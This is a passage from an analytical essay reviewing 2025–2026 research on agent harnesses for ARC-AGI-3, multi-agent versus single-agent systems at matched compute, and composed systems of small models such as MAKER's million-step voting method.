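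These shares are very uncertain, as Lencevicius stresses. Each number in the table comes from one run, and two runs of FT09 in the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. The share for retained reasoning depends on his decision to replace one run. Under his original rules, the first FT09 run that counted with summaries only scored 71.4, with the model clearing five of six levels, but it ended when the software's requests for a summary came back empty. He raised the limit on summary length and ran the game again, and the model scored 18.1. Using the earlier run instead lowers the share for retained reasoning from 57% to 35%. He had also picked games on which the published gap was large, so the 63 points are weak evidence about the average game.

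The best-supported finding is that summaries made a big difference on some games. On SB26, they raised the score from 5 to 100 without any retained reasoning. Scores on R11L hardly improved in any configuration, so forgetting was probably not what limited the model on that game.

If forgetting is the main problem, its effect should grow as a game goes on. In ARC Prize's published runs of the same model on all 25 public games, the Standard harness cleared 83% of the first and second levels it reached and 58% of those from the fourth onward. The Provider Adapter cleared 94% and 84%. The gap is wider on the later levels, but a run stops at the first level the model can't clear, so these percentages largely reflect where each run ended. Lencevicius concludes that the figures can't be used to tell whether the Provider Adapter's advantage grows or stays constant.

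### Logs and self-written tools

A coding agent can keep much more than a summary. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gives a basic coding agent a complete log of the game, which the agent searches with text patterns or short programs, so it doesn't need to decide in advance what will matter. In the terms of Lencevicius's experiment, the agent can look up facts it would otherwise lose.

The log also lets the agent test its theory of the game without using any actions. In one run, the agent wrote a script that replayed every recorded move and checked whether the agent's model of the rules predicted each resulting board. On the public games, with a limit of 500 actions, PRO-LONG matched or exceeded more specialised harnesses while using between a sixth and a quarter as many tokens.

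ARC Prize also ran Astra in this harness and found that it built its own set of tools for each game. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, track moving patrols, and compare its predictions with what had happened. In longer runs it produced small software libraries. A developer who wanted those tools a year earlier would probably have had to write them by hand. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so these runs measure the model and its tools together.

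Writing good tools for one game is easier than improving the harness for all of them. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) had models with fixed weights revise a harness meant to work across games, then tested the results on games not used in the revision. The models could build substantial harnesses, but their gains on the development games often didn't carry over to the held-out games. Of 18 final harnesses that were cheaper to run, only five gained more than five points on the held-out games. Choosing among the saved versions by their development scores recovered some of the lost benefit, so some models had evidently revised a good harness into a worse one. People have steered some of the same models to better harnesses, so the models had room to improve.

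### How much structure a coding agent needs

Many designs for ARC-AGI-3 require the agent to follow a particular method. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested whether such requirements help. All the agents had files, a command line and Python. The first only had to keep a written description of how the game worked. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. The third was also prompted regularly to simplify that program. The fourth also had to check the program against every recorded board, and was given templates and checking software.

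Each of the four agent designs played the 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of effort. Their average score rose from 34% with the weaker model at lower effort to 73% with the stronger model at higher effort. For any given model and effort level, the best and worst designs were only 5 to 14 points apart. The design with checking always scored highest, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the one with written descriptions. Requiring a simulator without the checks made GPT-5.5 perform slightly worse, perhaps because maintaining the simulator took effort away from the game.

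With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the simplest design cleared all 183 public levels and scored 96%. The most elaborate one scored 99% and used more than three times as many weighted tokens. A required method that had raised an older model's score by several points now added very little. Sutton's essay would lead one to expect this of procedures that people write into a harness.

However, a harness designed for the task still had some advantage. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (October 2026), Rodionov started with a general coding agent that could be used unchanged on quite different tasks, and made three comparisons. He first changed one instruction so that the agent would stop and report difficulties instead of always continuing. No person read these reports; a short script reminded the agent of its goal and told it to carry on. He next had the script restart the level after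 a lost game, although the agent already knew to do this. The last agent was an updated version of the one with written descriptions from his July study.

| Model and effort | General agent | Stops and reports | Scripted restarts too | Designed for the games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
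| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

These changes affected when the agent stopped to reconsider and whether it reliably followed its existing instructions. None of them gave it new facts about the games or a new general-purpose tool. Most of the figures are averages of three runs of the whole public set, which makes them more reliable than results from single runs.

Every gain also came with more computation. The agent designed for the games used nearly seven times as many weighted tokens as the general one with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and 1.7 times as many with Sol at maximum effort. Rodionov says his experiments can't separate better use of information from additional reasoning. An agent that clears more levels also plays for longer, so some of the extra computation may result from success rather than cause it.

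The instruction to stop and report also helped in seven of eight comparisons on a set of maze problems. On Terminal-Bench, a collection of practical command-line tasks, its effect ranged from -1.5 to +2.3 points. A command-line task comes with instructions and leaves its results in files, so an agent has less to discover and less information to lose. Harness effects on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore a poor guide to their size elsewhere.

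### Better harness or better model

Over the same months, models improved greatly in the Standard harness. The best semi-private score was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6, when the benchmark came out in March. It had reached 30.2% by July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and Astra raised it to 62.7% in September. ARC Prize reworded its prompt about notes in between, so the harness changed slightly, but a one-sentence change can hardly account for a 62-point rise. Changing Astra's harness added another 37 points.

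Another comparison makes the harness look more important. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the Standard harness, 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, and 89.6% in Rodionov's general coding agent. All three runs used the same weights, apparently at maximum effort. Tools alone may not explain the last increase, because Rodionov's agent also received pictures of the board, a description of the general conventions and up to 1,500 actions per level. A large action allowance can help an agent get past a hard level and score on the ones after it. Still, a harness effect of this size is comparable to six months of model progress.

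The effects of the model and the harness can't simply be added or ranked. A model that can't infer a rule gains nothing from a perfect record of its moves, and Opus 4.6 stayed at 0% on one game even with a harness that took it to 97% on another. A model that already scores 98% has little to gain from a harness. The harness makes the most difference when a model can work out what it needs but keeps losing track of it or fails to act on it.

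Model developers are also starting to provide some harness features themselves. Retained reasoning and compaction are now settings in OpenAI's programming interface, which a programmer can turn on without building anything. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up inside the model developers' own products, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. These results therefore strongly support the harness claim, but they support the composition claim less strongly, because it requires the surrounding system to keep adding capability that the next model doesn't absorb. They don't bear on the small-model claim.

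### Public scores and private ones

Comparisons between the public and semi-private games are unreliable, and ARC Prize has given conflicting descriptions of their relative difficulty. *ARC-AGI-3* called the public games materially easier in April. In its current testing policy, ARC Prize describes them as harder and expects a system to score higher on the semi-private set. In the Standard harness, however, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the official leaderboard (7.8%).

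Public scores can also mislead because anyone who designs a harness can study the public games, and a model released after March may have been trained on them. ARC Prize demonstrated the risk with a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. The self-reported public scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* range from 5.2% to 100%. Such scores can still show the effect of a harness if both versions of the system play the same games, as in Rodionov's experiments.

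A claim by Strands Agents, which makes an open-source kit for building agents, does not meet this condition. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5, compares it with the model's official 30.16%, and attributes the difference to the harness. But the agent played 25 games, the size of the public set, while the official score is for the semi-private set. The agent also had a command line, Python and a complete log in the style of PRO-LONG, none of which the Standard harness provides.

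The score is plausible, since Opus 5 also cleared nearly every level as a coding agent in Wu and colleagues' study, and the Strands agent wrote 734 scripts over its 25 games. It is less clear how general the harness was. The software that ran the games saved each board to one file and read the agent's moves from another, so the harness was more than the company's standard product. The code in the post leaves out the system prompt, which would contain any advice about the games. To measure what the harness added, Strands would have to run Opus 5 on the same 25 games in both harnesses.

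## One agent against many at equal compute

A team of agents reads and writes more text than one agent, so it may do better only because it uses more computation. A fair test lets the single agent use as many tokens as the team, for example by answering the question several times independently and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency.

### What a debate costs

In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens. For K agents and T rounds, it is

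k = KT + (T - 1)K(K - 1)r

where r is the share of an ordinary call's tokens that the model writes itself, the rest being the prompt. The first term counts the calls. The second counts the extra reading, because in every round after the first, each agent reads the other K - 1 answers.

Suppose that three agents debate for two rounds, and that each prompt and each answer takes 500 tokens, so r = 0.5. The six calls use 6,000 tokens. In the second round, each agent also reads two answers, which adds 3,000. The total is 9,000 tokens, enough for nine independent answers. The debate should therefore be compared with a vote over nine answers, not with a single answer. Five agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 35 independent answers.

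A comparison at unequal compute can still be informative when the single agent uses less than the team. If the single agent matches the team anyway, the team has no advantage at that level of compute. If the team wins, the result is inconclusive, because the single agent might have matched it with a few more samples.

### Discussion against voting

The usual comparison, between a debate among agents and a single agent's answer, can be misleading, as a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues shows. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated from the study's results that a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents 71.5%. But a vote over the five agents' first answers, before any of them had read the others', was correct 74.7% of the time, so the discussion made the result worse than a simple vote would have.

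His audit covers nine studies and 516 multi-agent configurations. Compared with votes or budget-matched single agents, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did no better in 74% of comparisons. The average probably overstates the deficit, since six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits and one study supplied 180 of the configurations. In the two studies that enforced a shared limit on some resource, the average deficit was only 1.2 points. The audit is good evidence that multi-agent systems have no consistent advantage, but weaker evidence that they are worse.

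Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran his own test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A debate among five copies scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used about 14,000. The 1.4-point difference in score is well within chance. When each agent read messages about unrelated questions instead of its peers' answers, the debate still scored 55.0%, so what the agents discussed contributed little. All five agents ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, whereas five independent answers agreed on a wrong answer for 2.4%.

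A simple model shows when discussion should help. Suppose that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents start out right, the expected change in that share is

(1 - p)a - pb

which is negative when p is above a/(a + b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 67%. Agents that start at 50% rise to 55% after one round, while agents that start at 80% fall to 76%. The model assumes that an agent is equally easy to sway however many of its peers are right, which is unrealistic, but it helps explain why discussion can improve weak agents and harm strong ones.

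### Equal thinking tokens

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens. These are the tokens a model writes while reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. Each question requires combining several facts. In the chain design, a planner splits the question into steps, workers take the steps in order, and another model call combines the results. The table shows average accuracy for four models on two sets of questions.

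| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Chain of workers | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens the models could hardly reason, so the teams' lead there has little practical meaning. The single agent did best at 1,000 tokens, but at 10,000 its lead over debate was less than a point. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, debate led 45.8% to 42.8%.

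The systems had the same limit on thinking tokens but did not always use the same number. Gemini models working alone often stopped well below the limit, and in one set of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chain wrote about twice as many thinking tokens as the single agent. The single agent's ties were therefore achieved with fewer thinking tokens, and extra thinking may explain some of debate's lead with Gemini. According to Tran and Kiela, Anthropic, whose own research system uses many agents, also attributes much of the apparent advantage of multi-agent systems to extra computation.

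### A result in favour of teams

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found the opposite with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. They measured compute as estimated running time and tried many settings of each method, up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer. A single answer scored 64.3%, and the best vote, over ten answers, scored 68.7%. Debate reached 70.0% and mixture-of-agents reached 71.4%, which are 1.3 and 2.7 points above voting. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model answer, a new layer of copies reads all the answers and writes improved ones, and after several layers a final call combines them.

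Adding agents did not always help. Debate improved with up to four agents and got worse with more. Extra rounds of debate lowered accuracy with two agents and made no noticeable difference with more than two. Voting levelled off at around ten answers. Mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size tested, which had five copies and four layers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies this result as undetermined because the comparison uses scores taken from cost curves at roughly similar cost and does not match cost question by question. With only 1,000 questions, each score also has a margin of error of almost three points, so debate's lead could easily be chance. Debate and mixture-of-agents also had more chances to get a lucky best score, because each had two settings to tune while voting had one.

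The mixture-of-agents result is harder to dismiss, because voting had apparently stopped improving. But in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on the same benchmark, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting with the same number of tokens. He used a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, and a small model may be much worse at combining several answers into a better one.

### What talking can add

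If all the agents have the same evidence, their messages can't contain any information about the answer that the evidence lacks. Five doctors discussing the same X-ray won't learn the result of a blood test that none of them has seen. The formal version is the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about whatever the data describe. *PACE* applies this theorem to agents.

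Agents with different evidence can gain information by talking. Suppose three agents each know one number and need to find out whether the sum is odd. One or two of them can't tell, but all three can once they share their numbers.

Tran and Kiela use the same theorem to compare a team with one agent that can read everything. The team bases its decision on messages its members wrote from the full text. A single agent could write those messages itself and make the same decision, so an ideal single agent never does worse. But a real agent may overlook a sentence that another points out, and rereading the same text often improves an answer, so the theorem doesn't show whether debate or voting works better than a single agent when real models are used.

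Agents with separate evidence also may not share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a task in which five agents choose among four candidates. All of them see four criteria that favour a wrong candidate, and each sees two of six other criteria that favour the right one. When one agent saw everything, Llama 3.1 8B picked the right candidate 92.5% of the time, using 777 tokens. With the evidence split, debate succeeded only 18.2% of the time and used about 23,600 tokens. A vote among agents with split evidence, using about as much compute as debate, succeeded 1.0% of the time. Both did worse than random guessing, which would have scored 25%.

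The agents failed mainly because they did not share what they knew. They all mentioned both of their private criteria in only 6% of the cases. A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters did no better. On 50 cases, it scored 100% with all the evidence and 0% when the evidence was split. Stronger models may share more, but this is a serious problem for the patchwork hypothesis, in which agents with different knowledge have to pool it.

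### Work that divides and work that doesn't

In most of these experiments, the agents worked on the same question. A company would more often want them to divide up a job. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this at Google and MIT on six benchmarks that require many steps with tools. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work separately and software joins their outputs without comparing them.
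- In a decentralised team, every agent exchanges messages with every other.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks what comes back.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct messages between workers.

The revised version of the paper covers 260 configurations with nine models. Each team had the same tools and the same limit on total steps as the single agent. The table shows each team's change relative to the single agent's score on five of the benchmarks.

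| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | -35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | -11% (independent) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | -2.1% (hybrid) | -14.9% (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | -39.1% (hybrid) | -70.0% (independent) |

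The largest gain was 28.2 percentage points (from 34.9% to 63.1%), and the largest loss was 39.8 points (from 56.8% to 17.0%). Averaged over all six benchmarks, the teams made almost no difference (-0.3%).

The records of individual runs show why the two extremes differ. To analyse a merger, one agent can study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third the effect on operations, and the orchestrator can then combine their reports. A single agent that worked through the sources in turn searched the filings superficially and covered too narrow a range of material. To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent only has to look up the recipe, move the materials and craft. The team of agents assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and spent much of its budget on messages between them.

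The formula Kim and colleagues fitted to all the results predicts that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The threshold is a rough guide at best. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone, just above the threshold, but 79% in centralised teams. On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, single agents averaged only 34.4%, but centralised teams did 19.2% worse. Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the statistical term behind the threshold also fails a stricter test in Kim and colleagues' own paper.

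The formula accounts for about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler formula that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36%, so detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated added almost nothing. The formula was better at ranking designs, and picked the best one for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

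Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams, whose orchestrator can catch mistakes, amplified them 4.4 times. They estimated these ratios from the extra tokens that coordination failures seemed to cause, not from the number of failed tasks. Independent teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%, so the teams' failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high. In the fitted formula, error amplification had no statistically significant effect once the other measurements were included. Central checking may well help, but by much less than the two ratios imply.

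### What messages leave out

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, explain such mixed results by what agents pass to one another. If every agent passed on everything it had read, the team could do exactly what a single agent does. Real agents pass on short summaries. A summary removes clutter, which makes the next agent's job easier, but it can also leave out something that agent needs. Yu and colleagues write the net gain at each handover as

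gain = H(M | m) - βΔ

where M is the first agent's full context and m is its message. H(M | m) is the amount of material the message leaves out, and Δ is the useful part of what is lost. The weight β is larger for stronger models, because they can find what they need in a cluttered context and so benefit less from a summary. The formula describes a trade-off and doesn't predict accuracy. Yu and colleagues also assumed that β rises with ability and did not measure it.

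In a test of this idea, agents followed the same plan in two ways. In one version, the full history stayed visible throughout. In the other, a separate worker did each step and received only a message from the previous worker. The table shows how many percentage points the separate workers gained or lost on three of the tasks.

| Task | What the next worker needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
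|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household text game | An object's location | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Office tasks | Exact records and addresses | -0.5 | -8.6 | -1.4 |
| Travel plans with strict limits | The whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | -23.3 |

The pattern broadly fits the explanation. Separate workers helped where a short message was enough, and their advantage shrank or reversed with the strongest model. But the comparison overstates the team's advantage, because following someone else's plan can lower a single agent's score. When an ordinary single agent made its own plan on the household game, the team still did much better with the weakest model but no better with the strongest. The single agent scored 36.6%, 50.7% and 90.3% with the three models, from weakest to strongest, and the team scored 54.5%, 55.2% and 89.5%.

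### Who designs the team

Several systems search automatically for a good team of agents for each kind of task. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them against a vote over five answers from one model. The vote was usually as good or better, and some of the teams cost about ten times as much. The main exception was a set of very difficult mathematics problems, on which teams of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better. GPT-5 with voting also outperformed the most elaborate teams of GPT-4o while using less than half the tokens, so the teams didn't make up for a weaker model.

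In many of the multi-agent systems, the agents barely worked as a team. In one, GPT-5 agents agreed unanimously from the start in more than 90% of cases, and giving every agent the same general role scored slightly higher than giving them specialist roles (54.4% against 53.4%). Another system searched for the best arrangement of calls, and half of its 14 final designs ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. This is an existing method, self-consistency, and the search used much more compute than applying it directly.

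Jwalapuram and colleagues then wrote a task that suits a team. The system has to find several investors' trades in long tables of share prices, work out when each investor could have reached a given profit, and say who got there first or last. Voting with GPT-5 scored 57.0%, and the automatic designs added at most 6 points. A team the researchers designed by hand scored 96.5% at a similar cost. The team handled all the investors in parallel, with one agent extracting the prices for each investor and another doing the arithmetic. The same design raised an open model, GPT-OSS, only from 26.1% to 36.1%, and it didn't help GPT-4o, which kept making errors in retrieval and arithmetic.

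The hand-designed team also had ordinary Python code to assign the work and compare the final dates, which the single model lacked, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts the tools as unmatched. A single agent with the same code might do nearly as well. The experiment shows that dividing the work well can improve results a lot, at least for a capable model, but not how much of the gain came from having several agents.

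### Agents that serve customers

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with another model playing the customer. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. Yang and Shi limited the tokens the team could write in total in each conversation, based on what a single agent used. They did not limit the tokens it could read, which favoured the team, because a single agent in their pilot read 57 tokens for every one it wrote.

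Over about 7,950 conversations, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed their checks, and tied in the other. The weighted average loss in the main analysis was 28 percentage points. In the two combinations where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. With the token limit removed, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens to do so.

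A design flaw explains an unknown share of this gap. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent departed from about three-quarters of its instructions to change a record. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run the full experiment with it. The 28-point gap is therefore the result for one flawed team, and a better one might lose by much less. Still, the flaw is a realistic example of a problem caused by dividing work, since a single agent would have had the tool descriptions and the customer's request in the same context.

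### When several agents are worth the cost

Multiple agents are best suited to jobs that divide into parts each agent can finish without knowing the others' results, as in the merger analysis. Their messages must also be able to carry everything the next agent needs. Splitting a sequential job among agents only adds reading and chances for error.

Using several agents makes sense when the evidence can't all be put in one place. For example, two hospitals may be unable to share patient records, but each could let an agent answer limited questions about its own. The designer then has to make sure the agents reliably disclose what they know, perhaps by requiring each one to report every relevant fact in a fixed format before any discussion. If one agent can read all the evidence, using only that agent is usually simpler and takes fewer resources.

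That advice depends on the agent being able to use what it reads. Tran and Kiela made the input harder to use by replacing random parts of it with unrelated tokens. The single agent did better when they replaced 30%, but the chain of workers was clearly ahead at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. An overfull or badly corrupted context can therefore justify using several agents, but some irrelevant text is probably not enough.

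A reliable checker can make discussion help agents that it would otherwise hurt. In the earlier example, right answers turned wrong with probability 0.1, and discussion lowered the accuracy of agents that started above 67%. If a test accepts every good change but only a tenth of the bad ones, that probability falls to 0.01 and the threshold rises to 95%. Agents that start at 80% then improve to about 83% in one round instead of falling to 76%. A single agent can use the same test on its own repeated attempts, so a fair comparison should let both use it. Without a checker, agents can vote on whole answers or on each tiny step of a long task, but voting works only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Mixing two small models from different companies made their errors less alike in one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's trials, but it raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 points.

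Equal-token comparisons don't measure speed. If four agents each read a quarter of a large file, they can finish in little more than a quarter of the time one agent would need, even if they use more tokens in total. Debate gains less from working in parallel, because each round can't start until the slowest agent has finished the previous one. When a customer needs an answer within the hour, a team that is only as accurate as a single agent may still be worth several times the price.

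## Small models in composed systems against large models

Comparisons of one agent with many usually use the same model for both, so they don't test how small models in a composed system compare with a large model. Few experiments give small models and a frontier model equally good tools, notes and checks. More often, researchers argue that small models are good enough for most of an agent's work, or show that extra structure can catch a small model's mistakes.

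### NVIDIA's case for small models

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, set out a detailed argument of the first kind at NVIDIA, the chip maker. They define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one person's agent. In 2025 that meant most models below 10 billion parameters. The argument has three premises:

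1. Small models are powerful enough for the language tasks in agents.
2. They suit those tasks better than large models do.
3. They cost less for the vast majority of them.

To support its first premise, the paper lists small models that match much larger ones on particular skills. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matches 30-billion-parameter models at common sense and coding, and an 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce beats GPT-4o at calling tools. Some of the comparisons favor the small model. The 70-billion-parameter models that SmolLM2 matches are two years older, and RETRO had a datastore and Toolformer had a calculator that the larger models lacked.

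The second premise is that small models suit the work agents do. An agent's prompts confine the model to a few narrow jobs, so most of a large model's abilities go unused. The software that reads the model's output also needs it in one exact format, and a developer can train a small model to produce only that format. The training takes a few hours of chip time and uses examples from the agent's logs. This argument is good when the work is repetitive, but weak when the next request may be unlike any in the logs.

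For the third premise, Belcak and colleagues estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

They also list the main counter-arguments:

- A large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that developers can design, train and run small models in ways that make up for this, and that agents split problems into parts too simple for deeper understanding to matter.
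- One large model that serves everybody may be cheaper per token, because its provider can keep the chips busy and spread the cost of staff. They concede that this is unsettled and depends on the case.
- The industry has already built its tools and data centres around large models, and this head start may last.

The reply to the first objection shows only that a small model can be good enough for a task. A developer could also train a large model for that task, and it might still perform better. The second objection could eliminate the savings. A small model that is 20 times cheaper when its chips are always busy loses that whole advantage when they are busy only 5% of the time.

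Belcak and colleagues present these views as their own, not NVIDIA's. But NVIDIA makes two of the model families they cite and both software products they name to show that small models are practical to run. It also sells chips for personal computers and data centres, so it would benefit if cheaper agents spread to both.

### What the small model leaves over

The paper reaches a more modest conclusion than its title suggests, recommending small models by default and sparing use of large ones where a job needs general reasoning or open conversation. Belcak and colleagues estimated the share of calls that specialised small models could reliably handle in three open-source agents. They put it at about 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen.

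These estimates come from reading how the agents work, and nobody tested them by swapping the models. The calls that small models can't take over are the difficult ones: designing a program's architecture, debugging, planning over several steps, and recovering from unexpected errors. An agent that sends those calls to a large model still depends on that model's abilities.

The share of calls that stay on the large model also limits the savings. If every call costs the same on the large model and the small model is 20 times cheaper, moving 60% of the calls to the small model reduces the bill to 0.4 + 0.6/20 = 43% of the original. If the small model were free, the bill would still be 40% of the original.

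The success of a composed system depends heavily on how reliably its small models handle each call. Suppose a job takes 100 calls and fails if any one of them fails. If a small model handles 60 of the calls with a 99% success rate and a large model handles the other 40 without error, the job succeeds 0.99^60 = 55% of the time. If the small model handles all 100, the job succeeds 37% of the time.

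### Repairing errors by voting

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Repeating each step can fix this with only three times as many calls. Suppose the software makes three independent calls per step and takes the majority answer. The step succeeds if at least two calls are right, which has a probability of 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or 99.97%. The success rate over 100 steps then rises to 97%.

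Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a more efficient vote. Their software keeps calling the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 - p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three, a step fails about once in a million times, compared with three times in 10,000 under the simple majority. Each step takes only 3.1 calls on average, because most votes end after three matching answers and only steps with differing answers need more.

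The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the job's length, so very long jobs are practical if p is high. The table applies the formula to a job of 1,048,575 steps, with a target of a 95% chance of finishing without an error.

| Success rate of one call | Lead needed | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

In principle, repeated calls can make a model that is right 60% of the time as dependable as one that is right 99% of the time. But this takes about 50 times as many calls, so the weaker model would cost more even if each call were 20 times cheaper. Small models are therefore economical only on steps that they already do nearly as well as large ones.

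### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI laboratory of the consulting firm Cognizant, tested their voting method on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2^20 - 1 moves, which is the number of steps in the table. Earlier researchers had found that reasoning models could write out the full solution for five or six disks but almost never for many more.

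The system, called MAKER, handles each move separately:

1. A new call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It doesn't see the rest of the history.
2. The model answers with the next move and the position that results.
3. The software discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. Calls continue until one answer leads by three votes. Its position then becomes the input to the next step.

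The third step treats rambling and bad formatting as signs of confusion. The error rate was about one in 1,000 for short answers but about one in ten for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens.

MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Meyerson and colleagues describe this as a relatively small model, but OpenAI has not published its size. The researchers calculated that an open model with 20 billion parameters would have been cheaper, but chose GPT-4.1-mini because its service was more dependable.

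The run strongly supports the harness claim, since no model could have written out a million moves correctly in one attempt. It is weaker evidence for the small-model claim, because Meyerson and colleagues did not run a frontier model in the same system, and their estimates imply that one would also have succeeded, at a higher price. On short samples of single moves, small models made errors about as rarely as more advanced reasoning models did, so using a more capable model brings almost no benefit once a task is broken into steps this easy.

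Meyerson and colleagues also acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. They excluded such tools to test whether models can carry out clear instructions over a great many steps. A single model with a code interpreter would solve the puzzle much more cheaply.

### When nobody supplies the steps

MAKER's prompt contained the strategy, and people had decided in advance what counted as a step. Meyerson and colleagues tested execution, which they distinguish from insight, or working out how to solve the problem. The Towers of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide, because a short list of disk positions contains everything the next call needs. Work like Ngo's essay can't be summed up so briefly between steps.

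If the system has to find its own plan, voting can make a small model worse. Suppose that, given two plausible plans, a small model chooses the right one 45% of the time and a large model 60% of the time. If voting continues until one plan leads by ten votes, the large model settles on the right plan 98% of the time and the small one only 12% of the time. Voting widens the gap from 15 percentage points to 86 because it makes the plan each model chooses more often even more likely to win.

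Plans are also harder to count than moves, because two calls may produce the same plan in different words. The system then needs a way to check whether the plans match, and that check can also be wrong.

In a preliminary extension, Meyerson and colleagues had some agents propose ways to split a problem in two and others vote on the proposals, and they report promising results on multiplying long numbers. But multiplication has a well-known procedure that appears many times in models' training data, so it is an easy test of whether agents can find new ways to divide work. The paper leaves open whether some important problems can't be split this finely, or have splits that are too hard to find.

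### When the calls fail together

Voting also helps only if the calls make different mistakes. If all three calls fail on the same 1% of steps, the majority is right on 99% of steps, just like a single call, and the success rate over 100 steps falls back to 37%.

A model's average success rate can hide this kind of problem. Suppose the model prefers a particular wrong answer on one step in 100,000. This barely affects its average, but a million-step job contains about ten such steps, and taking more votes on them would only confirm the wrong answer.

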